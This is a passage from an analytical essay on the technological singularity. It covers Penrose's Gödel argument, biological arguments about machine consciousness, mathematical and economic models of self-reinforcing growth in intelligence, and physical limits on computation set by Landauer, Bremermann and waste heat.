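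The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued for a limit on computers' performance. His book *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a computer could apply. For any formal system F that covers basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G about whole numbers that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". If F is consistent, meaning that it does not contradict itself, it cannot prove G, so G is true.

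Suppose that F captured everything human mathematicians could ever establish. They could still follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true, although F cannot prove it, which contradicts the supposition. Penrose concluded that mathematical insight is not a computation, and he looked for its source in undiscovered physics that the brain might use.

Putnam had answered an argument of this kind in 1960. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematicians would have to know that F is consistent. A system that captured all of human mathematical ability would be enormously complicated, and nobody could expect to see at a glance that it was free of contradictions. Experts have been wrong about much simpler systems, as when Gottlob Frege thought his system for arithmetic was secure until Bertrand Russell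 wrote to him in 1902 to point out a contradiction in it. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct such mistakes and that what matters is what they can see beyond doubt, but most logicians who have examined Penrose's argument reject it.

Since then, computers have become very good at mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also exists in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In the same month, Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which refuted a central assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. One of Anthropic's Claude models had found the core algorithm without human input.

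These results are strong evidence about performance, because they show that silicon computers can do original research in mathematics, the field from which Penrose took his best example of human insight. The models learned from human mathematics, which a critic could call borrowing insight from people, but human mathematicians also learn from their predecessors, and the models' results were new.

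The proofs do not refute Penrose's logical claim, and no list of proofs could. Anything that Lean accepts has a derivation in a fixed formal system, so a program that listed every possible derivation would eventually reach it, given far longer than the age of the universe. Gödel's theorem does not prevent machines from finding such results. To support his claim, Penrose needs a truth that people can see but no such program can derive. The proofs do undermine the practical worry that machines without this special insight would be poor at mathematics, because a great deal of research evidently does not require the insight, if it exists.

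A proof is not evidence of whether the prover has experiences. A reader can check it line by line without knowing whether the prover felt anything, and it is equally good either way.

### Energy

The philosopher Paul Thagard (2022) argues in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* that material matters to thinking, because real information processing needs energy, and how a system gets and uses energy depends on its material. Functionalists who describe a mind as pure organisation leave this out.

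Seth discusses a related argument, which builds on the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's idea of "mortal computation". An ordinary program can outlive its machine because computers use energy to correct errors, so that every 1 stays a 1 and every 0 stays a 0. Brains run on so little energy that they probably cannot do the same. If they compute at all, their computations may be inseparable from the tissue that performs them.

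Both arguments count against the claim that a mind could run equally well on any material, but they do not show that it can run on only one. It may be impossible to reproduce a brain's methods outside a brain, but a computer may still reach the same results by its own methods, using more energy. For performance, the material affects energy use and speed, and a machine that needed too much energy could be impractical.

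The link from energy to experience is weaker, because it is not obvious why a system that uses more power should feel less. Poczobut, in *Czy świadomość jest niezależna od substratu?* ("Is consciousness independent of its substrate?"), quotes Thagard as saying that some future simulations might be conscious, but that it is equally plausible that they will not be, "just as simulations of ocean waves are not wet".

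### Biological naturalism

Seth goes further and argues that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. This is his version of biological naturalism, a name from Searle. He allows that living systems might not be carbon-based, so he is not a "carbon-chemistry chauvinist", as an old Time essay, *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*, put it.

Seth's positive case begins with predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensory signals and corrects the guess when the signals don't fit. On his account, what we experience is the brain's best guess. Some of these guesses concern the state of the body, and their main purpose is to keep it within the limits that life requires. He thinks emotions, which feel good or bad, come from these guesses about the body. The same need for self-maintenance extends to single cells, which continually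 rebuild themselves, whereas computers do not. Seth also draws on the free energy principle, a mathematical framework in which living things persist by minimising a quantity that, under certain assumptions, amounts to prediction error. He infers that conscious AI is unlikely on current lines but becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

The commentators on Seth's article disagreed about how much of his argument is right. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, accepts that biology matters but thinks prediction is the wrong foundation. A male funnel-web spider could avoid nearly all surprises by staying in his den, but he would never mate. A coral that releases its eggs and sperm at the right moment never finds out whether it succeeded, so good timing does not make its later sensations more predictable. Godfrey-Smith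 argues that animals act to get things done and that perception serves action. If he is right, Seth loses his main link between life and experience, and biological naturalists need another one.

Kleiner raises a different problem. Engineers already build systems that use predictive processing, continuous-time hardware or robot bodies, and they may find self-maintenance useful too. If one of these properties is what makes living things conscious, machines could soon have it. If biological naturalists respond each time by choosing another property that machines still lack, their choice is ad hoc. To avoid this, Kleiner defines biological naturalism as the claim that no formal description captures what conscious organisms have in common. That would exclude anything built to a specification, but it is hard to see how anyone could test it. *Diverse Intelligence*, another reply to Seth, uses hybrids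 of evolved and engineered material to argue that there are very unlikely to be convincing limits on what conscious systems can be made of.

Seth's argument is mainly about experience. He accepts that a good enough simulation of intelligence can count as real intelligence, though he thinks some biological forms may prove infeasible to simulate. *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) describes a version of biological naturalism that is more exposed to evidence. It holds that consciousness requires some broad kind of functional or behavioural sophistication that computers cannot reach, so it becomes harder to defend as computers learn to do more. Schwitzgebel does not find either of the two forms of biological naturalism he discusses entirely compelling.

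### A singularity without experience

The feedback loop depends only on how well each system performs. If a system with no conscious experience designs a better chip, the next system to run on that chip gains just as much as it would if the designer had been conscious. A singularity could therefore enormously increase problem-solving on Earth while the amount of conscious experience stayed the same or even fell.

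Conscious experience might be necessary for some tasks, such as judging which research problems are worth pursuing. A machine without it would then do those tasks badly, and its builders would see this in the results. They would have to find a substitute or build a machine that had experience, perhaps without knowing they had done so. Either way, the machines' abilities would determine whether the loop of self-improvement sped up or stalled.

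Whether the material matters therefore depends on whether the question is about what the minds can do or whether they are conscious. If Seth is right, the most capable minds would be conscious after a transition through enhanced human brains but might not be after one through conventional computers, even if both transitions produced the same inventions.

Vinge treated the two questions as one in 1993. He thought there might never be a singularity if Searle or Penrose was right, because nothing would ever "wake up" and hardware progress would stall. Searle's argument doesn't imply a stall, because a program that understands nothing could still design hardware, just as his Chinese room gives fluent answers in Chinese. Penrose's argument is a more serious objection because it concerns performance, but hardware would stall only if chip design needed the insight he thinks computers lack, which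 is hard to believe after the proofs of 2026.

Vinge's biological route to a singularity would stay open even if Searle and Penrose were both right. Searle thought that brains have whatever causal powers understanding requires, and Penrose thought that they use physics no computer can imitate. A brain improved by genes or drugs would keep both, though improved brains would still have to produce even better ones fast enough to sustain the feedback loop.

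## How growth in intelligence could feed on itself

Whether a feedback loop keeps itself going depends on how much each gain in intelligence speeds up the next, which the simplest model represents with a single number.

### The growth equation

Write I for the level of intelligence and dI/dt for the rate at which it rises. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation of a kind that economists often use:

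dI/dt = k I^p

The constant k sets the overall pace. The returns exponent, p, determines how strongly the pace depends on the intelligence already reached. If p is 0, smarter designers progress no faster than the first ones did. If p is 1, doubling intelligence doubles the rate of progress, and if p is 2, doubling intelligence quadruples it.

To solve the equation, let I start at 1, divide both sides by I^p and integrate over time, t. For every p except 1, this gives

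I^(1 − p) = 1 + (1 − p)kt.

When p is below 1, the right-hand side rises steadily and I grows as a power of time. With p = 0.5 and k = 0.1 a year, I = (1 + 0.05t)², which is 2.25 after ten years. When p is exactly 1, I grows exponentially, as e^(kt), and reaches 2.72 after ten years with the same k. When p is above 1, the right-hand side falls to zero at t = 1/((p − 1)k), and I becomes infinite. With p = 2 and the same k, I = 1/(1 − 0.1t), which becomes infinite after ten years.

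| p | I after 10 years | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years |
| 1 | 2.72 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
| 2 | infinite | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years |

The threshold is p = 1. Each doubling takes longer than the last if p is below 1, and less time if p is above 1. With p = 0.5, growth still adds a larger amount each year, but a smaller percentage. "Accelerating growth" here means that the percentage is rising, though the philosopher David Thorstad notes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the term can also refer to the amount added.

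Growth above the threshold is not necessarily fast. With p = 1.1 and the same k, I takes a century to reach infinity. After ten years it is 2.87, compared with 2.72 for p = 1 and 2.59 for p = 0.9, and the three would be hard to tell apart with rough data. After a century the equation gives about 1,000 for p = 0.9, about 22,000 for p = 1, and infinity for p = 1.1.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. He takes the infinity in the equation as a sign that it omits something, such as a physical limit, that must take effect first. The equation could still describe a large part of the rise. Kurzweil could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge, so he preferred dI/dt = k I log I, whose solution grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date.

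### What "intelligence" could measure

The equation requires a number for I, but intelligence has no agreed unit. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the standard rating. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

Changing the scale changes p. If someone measures J = I² instead of I, the exponent becomes 1 + (p − 1)/2, so 2 turns into 1.5 and 0.5 turns into 0.75. Squares, roots and other powers can move p nearer to 1 or further from it, but never from one side of 1 to the other. Taking a logarithm can change p from 1 to 0, because the logarithm of an exponentially growing quantity grows in a straight line.

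Whether growth is faster than exponential therefore depends on the scale. A claim that growth heads for infinity at a particular date depends less on the scale, because if I passes every finite level before year ten, so does its logarithm. Ord imagines one exception, in which a system is measured by the average time between its mistakes. That number goes to infinity when the system becomes perfectly reliable at its tasks, even though the system is not infinitely intelligent.

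The most useful scale for the feedback loop is probably the number of human researchers whose work a system can do. Economists who model AI often use something similar. Ord points out that, strictly speaking, they are modelling a labour explosion, since it produces more workers but not necessarily brighter ones.

### Cycle time

The equation also treats improvement as continuous, but a better system can't start work on the next one until it is finished. Ord calls the time it takes to finish each system the generation time, and thinks most models leave it out.

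The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff gave the classic example in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of work by their designers, and the designers are themselves programs running on the latest computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

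by which time there have been infinitely many doublings.

In this example, the gain in each cycle never grows, so all the acceleration comes from the cycles getting shorter. Ord proves that if cycle time never falls below some minimum, growth cannot reach infinity by any finite date, however large the gains. Cycles also have to shrink quickly enough. If they take 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their total length has no limit, so growth still never reaches infinity by a finite date.

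If each cycle takes 25 years and adds 10%, intelligence grows to 1.1⁴, or 1.46 times its starting level, in a century. If each cycle took two years instead, it would grow to about 117 times that level, and if each took one year, to nearly 13,800 times.

The route to greater intelligence can affect whether growth accelerates, partly because it affects how long each cycle of improvement takes. A program that designs better computers shortens its own cycle. If each generation has to grow up before it can do research, the cycle stays much the same, because a cleverer child doesn't reach adulthood much sooner. Growth on such a route can accelerate only if the gains get larger. Even gains of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% over four successive generations would multiply intelligence by just 2.4 in a century.

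Improving computers also involves some slow steps. Suppose six months of Solomonoff's first two-year cycle are spent building a factory, and faster thinking does not shorten that time. The cycles then take 24 months, 15 months, 10.5 months and so on, levelling off at six months. Growth accelerates at first and then settles into fast exponential growth. Ord thinks a pattern like this is quite plausible for AI: the percentage growth rate rises while cycle time falls, holds steady once the cycle can shrink no further, and declines as the system nears some ceiling.

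### Chalmers's argument

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, Chalmers (2010) broke Good's reasoning into steps that a critic could accept or reject one at a time. The steps are that people will build human-level AI, that AI more intelligent than any human will soon follow, and that this AI will lead to superintelligence, which he described as at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each step assumes that no disaster, lack of motivation or deliberate prevention gets in the way.

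Going from human-level AI to something better requires an extendible method, meaning one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent results. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar problem, since beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is not a more intelligent one. Chalmers thought that genetic engineering might make reproduction extendible, and that emulated researchers might help to find another method that was extendible. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution already looked extendible.

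So a method can produce human-level intelligence but nothing smarter. The "small leap" that Vinge described to Kelly, from machines as smart as humans to smarter ones, is a safe assumption only if the builders reach the human level by an extendible method.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) answered that his argument only requires a method extendible enough to get past the human level. He expects more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods.

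The later growth depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the intelligence of the systems one can design. If each system can design one 10% more intelligent than itself, the gains compound, and 49 such steps multiply intelligence by more than a hundred. Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for enough steps to reach superintelligence.

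With a fixed cycle time, equal percentage gains produce exponential growth, so the thesis corresponds to p = 1. Proportional gains can sustain the loop but do not accelerate it. Thorstad points out that exponential growth can be slow: at 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. Chalmers's most dramatic case adds Solomonoff's shrinking cycles. Speed doubles and intelligence rises by 10% in every two years of the machines' own time, so both pass every finite level within four calendar years.

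The thesis could easily be false. Chalmers describes a case in which a 10% gain in one generation leads to a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on, so that intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level. As evidence against such a decline, he notes that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance.

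Thorstad finds this evidence very thin. A single observation from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, cannot show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, so intelligence and design ability are not the same thing. Both criticisms of the evidence seem right to me, but they leave the thesis unsupported rather than refuted.

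Chalmers partly answered the worry about design ability. His argument requires only some ability that improves people's or machines' capacity to create more of that same ability, which need not be general intelligence. Programming skill might be such an ability. If it grew explosively, any abilities that go with it would grow too, perhaps including scientific reasoning but perhaps not wisdom.

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences offered a parody of Good's argument. If a superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher, and teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, then a superteacher could train even better ones, leading to a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this. Chalmers suggested that it is unclear whether ordinary training can be extended to produce a superteacher, that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better, and that the brain's capacity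 limits what any pupil can absorb. The parody shows that Good's argument does not establish an explosion without facts about the particular technology.

### Returns on reinvested thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) framed the issue as one of returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much thinking ability a system gains when it uses that ability to improve itself. He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, and dies away if it leads to fewer than one.

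In Fermi's reactor the average was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the decay of fission products, and without them the average would have been below 1. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge immediately, had averaged 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Growth would have been about 1,200 times as fast with the same return per round, because each round would have been shorter.

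Yudkowsky sketched three outcomes for AI. In a "fizzle", an AI that invests an amount of work w in itself gains only the logarithm of w. If w is 100, for example, the first round raises it to 104.61, and later rounds never raise it above 104.66. In a "combustion", AIs take over more and more of the work in a world economy that already reinvests its gains, and growth gradually speeds up. In an "explosion", an AI improves itself by large factors in a short time.

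He favoured the explosion, mainly because all technological progress so far has come from brains of essentially the same design. People have used their discoveries to improve tools and schools, but never to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could make the equivalent changes to itself. He also argued that better brains had not become exponentially harder to produce, because evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admitted that this was a great oversimplification.

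Hanson distrusted arguments built on quantities nobody has measured, and preferred to extrapolate from past changes in growth. He counted four, each with a different beginning: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From their timing he inferred that another might come within a century and leave the economy doubling in a week to a month, compared with roughly fifteen years now. Yudkowsky replied that everyone who reasons this way picks a different set of past events and gets a different answer.

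Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected a huge acceleration but disagreed about its source. Hanson's main model was an economy that could copy human-level minds cheaply, while Yudkowsky thought that faster, larger and above all better-designed minds would matter far more than additional ones.

### The economists' ratio

Economists have a more exact version of the threshold, based on a growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995:

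dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and is lower when researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β is above 0 and is higher when the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster.

With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so percentage growth slows down. Jones explained steady growth by a rising number of researchers. AI could supply them in another way. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many automated researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A in the equation raises the exponent to

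p = 1 + λ − β.

This is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, that is, when the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. With λ at 0.75, growth accelerates if β is 0.5 (r = 1.5) and slows if β is 1 (r = 0.75). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the same ratio, and notes that the model is conservative because it holds the stock of computers fixed, when in practice the stock is likely to grow.

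The parameter r is the number of times technology doubles when total research effort to date doubles. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes three cases. Progress fades if r is below 1, continues at the same rate if r equals 1, and accelerates for as long as r stays above 1. Estimates of r for AI research are close enough to 1 that it is unclear which case applies.

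The ratio is also easier to measure than p, because it doesn't depend on the units of technology. Squaring the scale used to measure A halves both the boost from extra research effort and the drag from harder ideas, so their ratio stays the same.

The simple model assumes that only the total quantity of research effort matters. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that some number of first-year computer science students must then be able to do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research a computer can do on tasks that AI can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform.

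Progress in efficiency and progress in capability each have their own returns ratio. With fixed computers and human staff, growth accelerates only if both ratios are above 1, however high one of them is. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks without any new research labour.

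The loop also breaks if better technology stops producing more research effort. The routes differ in how they produce it. More efficient software immediately provides more automated researchers, whereas a better brain implant makes its users better researchers without adding people.

World population shows what can happen when such a link fails. The economist Michael Kremer found that over the very long run population had grown at a rate roughly proportional to its size. This fits a loop in which more people have more ideas and those ideas support more people. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended a curve of this kind and got an infinite population in 2026. Growth slowed instead, as people had fewer children even while technology improved, and Thorstad cites a projection that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

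### Why the gains might shrink

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. He thinks the difficulty comes from the research problems rather than from who works on them, so AI systems doing research would face it too. Tadepalli gives examples from AI. Developers can remove duplicated text from their training data, or correct the balance between a model's size and the amount of data, but they can make each discovery only once.

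The best-known evidence comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found, as Thorstad reports, that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Chip makers kept up Moore's law, a doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, only by using far more labour and money. The decline in medicine was steeper. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s.

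These figures show that β is above zero, which the economists' model already assumes, but not that r is below 1. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort grew eighteenfold, or a little more than four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of transistors. On these figures, a loop through chip design would accelerate if doubling the transistors increased research effort by more than about 15%.

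Thorstad gives reasons to doubt that extra hardware helps so much. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covers chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power rose exponentially while performance rose linearly at best. Part of this pattern comes from the choice of scale, because the chess and Go results use Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. The survey also did not measure how much research the computers could do, which is what matters for the loop.

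Vinge's half-joking law that software's effectiveness rises only with the logarithm of hardware power is an extreme version of the same worry, but it would not necessarily stop the loop. Let H be hardware power and S = log H the effectiveness of the software that designs the hardware. If the percentage growth rate of hardware is proportional to S, then dH/dt = kSH, so dS/dt = kS. Software effectiveness therefore grows exponentially, and hardware grows even faster, following the equation that Kurzweil preferred.

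If hardware ideas also become harder to find, however, the growth rate of hardware is proportional to S/H^β. Under Vinge's law, S grows only as the logarithm of H, which any positive power of H eventually outgrows. The growth rate therefore falls towards zero in the long run, even if β is small.

Hanson had raised a broader doubt in 1998. Progress sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years although brains did not get faster, and computers became enormously faster during the twentieth century without much increase in the rate of progress. He also thought that AI advanced through many small insights rather than a few big ones, and that these took years of reading and experience to accumulate. His point about computers applies less to machines that do the research themselves, because twentieth-century computers mostly did calculations for human researchers, who still thought at the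 usual speed.

Bottlenecks can slow the loop even when ideas are plentiful. Thorstad notes that if designers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Chan and colleagues say possible bottlenecks in AI research include experiments that need scarce computing power and training runs that can take three months or more.

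Thorstad accepts that falling research productivity may do little to prevent a modest advance beyond present knowledge. He objects to the idea of growth by many orders of magnitude, because even a small decline in productivity compounds over many cycles. Chalmers replies that a capable designer need not keep making small improvements to the same design, and can jump to a promising one that is quite different. In Thorstad's comparison, this means moving to another pond, which could be another route to greater intelligence.

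## How far "growth without limit" could go on Earth

Switching routes can delay the point at which gains run out, but every route on Earth draws on the same finite supply of matter and energy. In the 1998 discussion, Vinge agreed that his version of the singularity "does not imply that anything become 'infinite'", and he thought the suggestion of infinity was probably the greatest weakness of the word "singularity".

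He was answering Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, who had remarked that "a simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular, and that such terms always exist. Such a term does remove the infinity, but the rise may still be enormous and sudden. In the earlier example, dI/dt = kI², I becomes infinite after ten years. If we subtract a drag term, cI³, with c a millionth of k, the drag is negligible at first, but it increases faster than the growth it opposes, and I levels off at a million. The timing hardly changes, however, as I passes half a million about an hour after it would have become infinite without the drag.

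Human population growth met a resistive term of this kind when people began to have fewer children. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot had calculated in *Doomsday* that the population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if nothing slowed its growth. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday and the calculation had a margin of five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026) writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to act as a "people-stat" long before then. Population growth slowed for reasons other than a lack of room, and growth in intelligence could also stop for reasons unrelated to physics.

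"Without limit" can mean something weaker than "infinite". *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) points out that Alan Turing's idealised computer performs only finite computations, but can always have more time and memory. Intelligence could grow without limit in this sense if it were finite at every date but eventually passed every finite level. The phrase could also mean that a limit exists but is too far away to restrain growth for a long time.

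### The physical limits of computation

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 K (27°C), this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that the basic laws of physics never turn two different states into the same one. If a computer resets a bit to 0 and keeps no record of its old value, the lost information has to end up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. Cooling the computer doesn't help, because the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the cooling saves.

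Most physicists accept Landauer's principle, but *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) lists opposing objections to it. Some critics think a well-designed device could erase information without releasing the minimum heat the principle requires, while others think every logical operation has to release that much heat, even one that erases nothing.

Quantum theory also limits how fast a computer can run. Hans Bremermann proposed in 1962 that a computer could process at most about 10⁴⁷ bits a second for each gram of its mass, or 10⁷⁵ for a computer with the mass of the Earth. Lloyd thinks Bremermann misread the uncertainty principle, and instead uses a later theorem, which states that a system with average energy E needs a time of at least h/4E, where h is Planck's constant, to change into a distinguishably different state. If a one-kilogram computer could use all of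 its mass-energy to compute, it could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, though its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Lloyd estimates about 10⁴⁰ operations a second for a kilogram of ordinary matter with one bit stored on each atomic nucleus.

Bremermann ignored the time signals take to cross a computer. A smaller processor shortens this delay, but one that is too small for its mass collapses into a black hole. Gorelik (2009), in *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics*, combined these two facts and found that no processor working one step at a time can exceed about 10⁴³ steps a second, whatever its mass. Lloyd's larger total is compatible with this because it adds up many parts working in parallel.

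The delay matters much sooner at the scale of a planet. Light needs about 0.067 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth, so the most distant parts of a planet-sized mind could exchange a signal and a reply only about seven times a second. Such a mind would have to do most of its thinking locally.

Waste heat sets another limit, since the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Computers powered by sunlight falling on the ground would add little heat, because most of that light becomes heat anyway, but those powered by fusion or by energy beamed down from orbit would add more. A planet radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so doubling the heat it has to shed would raise that temperature by about 19%, taking the Earth's average surface temperature from about 15°C to about 70°C. Sunlight is therefore a generous estimate of the energy computers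 could use if people are to go on living on the planet.

### What reversible computing escapes

Landauer's limit applies only to steps that lose information. An AND gate loses information because an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any computation in reversible steps, which keep enough information to run backwards. In principle, such a computer could use far less than kT ln 2 of energy per step.

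Tolpygo, Golden and Semenov (2025), in *Demonstration of Superconductor Shift Registers with Energy Dissipation Below Landauer's Thermodynamic Limit*, sent bits around a superconducting ring of 256 junctions. At up to about 1.4 billion cycles a second, each shift used less energy than Landauer's limit, kT ln 2. This does not contradict Landauer, because the limit applies to erasing a bit and a shift only moves it. But shifting bits is the simplest operation in computing, and a second ring with components meant for reversible logic used about 16 times the limit.

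Reversible computers are still subject to the quantum speed limit, and their signals still travel no faster than light. They also produce some heat, because they make errors. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* explains that a computer must dissipate at least Landauer's minimum energy for each bit of noise it expels, unless it stores the noise, which takes up memory. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would need about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun, even if it made only one error in ten billion operations.

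### Estimating the headroom

For computers that do erase bits, energy is a much tighter limit than speed. A kilogram of matter working at Lloyd's rate of 10⁴⁰ operations a second, and erasing one bit per operation at 300 K, would need about 170 times as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun.

Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. If computers used all of it at Landauer's limit, they could perform

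1.7 × 10¹⁷ ÷ (2.9 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 6 × 10³⁷ erasures a second.

Suppose that each of eight billion human brains performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that a machine erases one bit for each operation. All the brains together perform 8 × 10²⁴ operations a second, so the machines could do about 7 trillion times as much. That is room for about 43 doublings. Less generous assumptions reduce the number:

| Assumption | Doublings available |
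|---|---|
| One erasure per operation, all sunlight, 10¹⁵ operations per brain | 43 |
| 10 erasures per operation | 39 |
| 1,000 erasures per operation | 33 |
| 1% of sunlight | 36 |
| 10¹⁸ operations per brain | 33 |
| The last three changes together | 16 |

Even 16 doublings would multiply humanity's total by more than 65,000.

The figure for the brain is the least certain, but the energy brains need limits how far off the estimate can be because of it. At roughly 20 watts each, eight billion brains run on about a millionth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Even if brains were already as efficient as physics allows, machines that matched their efficiency could do a million times as much as all those brains by using all the sunlight, which is 20 doublings. The other 23 doublings depend on machines being much more efficient than brains.

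*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, gives a rough estimate that starts from the AI chips of the time instead of from brains. Assuming about ten erasures per arithmetic operation, it estimates that chips could become about a million times more efficient, and that the energy they use could grow about 100,000-fold on Earth-based solar power. Together these come to about 37 doublings. Capturing the Sun's whole output would add about 30 more, but mostly beyond the Earth.

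### Computation is not intelligence

These estimates count operations, and more operations do not always make a system more intelligent. Bremermann gave the example of a mosaic of 100 by 100 cells, each black or white, which has about 10³⁰¹⁰ possible patterns. A computer with the mass of the Earth, working at 10⁷⁵ bits a second, could never go through them all, so finding a good pattern requires a method that avoids most of the search.

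Better software could take intelligence well beyond what 43 doublings of hardware suggest. Forethought estimated that software could become about a trillion times more efficient, which is another 40 doublings. Its starting point was that a person learns using about 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime, a hundred-thousandth of the amount it projected for training GPT-6. It then included several more factors of ten, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution is unlikely to have produced the best possible brain. This estimate is much more speculative than the energy calculation, since no physical law determines how much thinking can be done with each operation.

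Growth could also stop far below the physical ceiling. Ord doubts that unlimited computing power would make current AI systems good at every intellectual task, because much of their recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a program can check. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict some chaotic systems. Ord adds that the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network far short of the best possible algorithm. An intelligence explosion that began with one technology could therefore level off lower than one that began with another, unless the minds it produced found a way to switch technologies.

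Conscious experience need not grow with computing. If Seth is right that only living things are conscious, trillions of times more computing might not add any conscious experience.

### The S-curve objection

Many critics say that growth which looks exponential is the early part of an S-curve, which steepens and then levels off. The computer scientist Nick Szabo argues that physics guarantees this, because information processing depends on how many particles a civilisation can reach. Even if the civilisation spread through space, that number could grow only with the cube of time, so each doubling would take longer than the last. Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm and later worked on theories of the brain, argued that self-improving machines would run into limits on how big and fast computers can be. He thought they would lead to the same place as ordinary progress, only a bit sooner.

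The forecaster Theodore Modis thinks the growth of complexity has already passed its midpoint. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), he used 28 milestones from the Big Bang to the internet. He assumed that all were equally important, so the closer together they fell, the faster complexity was growing. The S-curve he fitted had its midpoint around 1990 and put the next two milestones at about 2033 and 2078. An exponential curve fitted to the same data put five milestones between 2009 and 2021, but Modis saw none.

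The two curves fit the earlier data about equally well, so much of Modis's case depends on the most recent points and on his judgement of what counts as a milestone. AI systems that help to build their successors, which Ord describes, are an obvious candidate for a list of milestones compiled now. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) argues more broadly that S-curves deserve as much scrutiny as the exponential curves Modis attacks.

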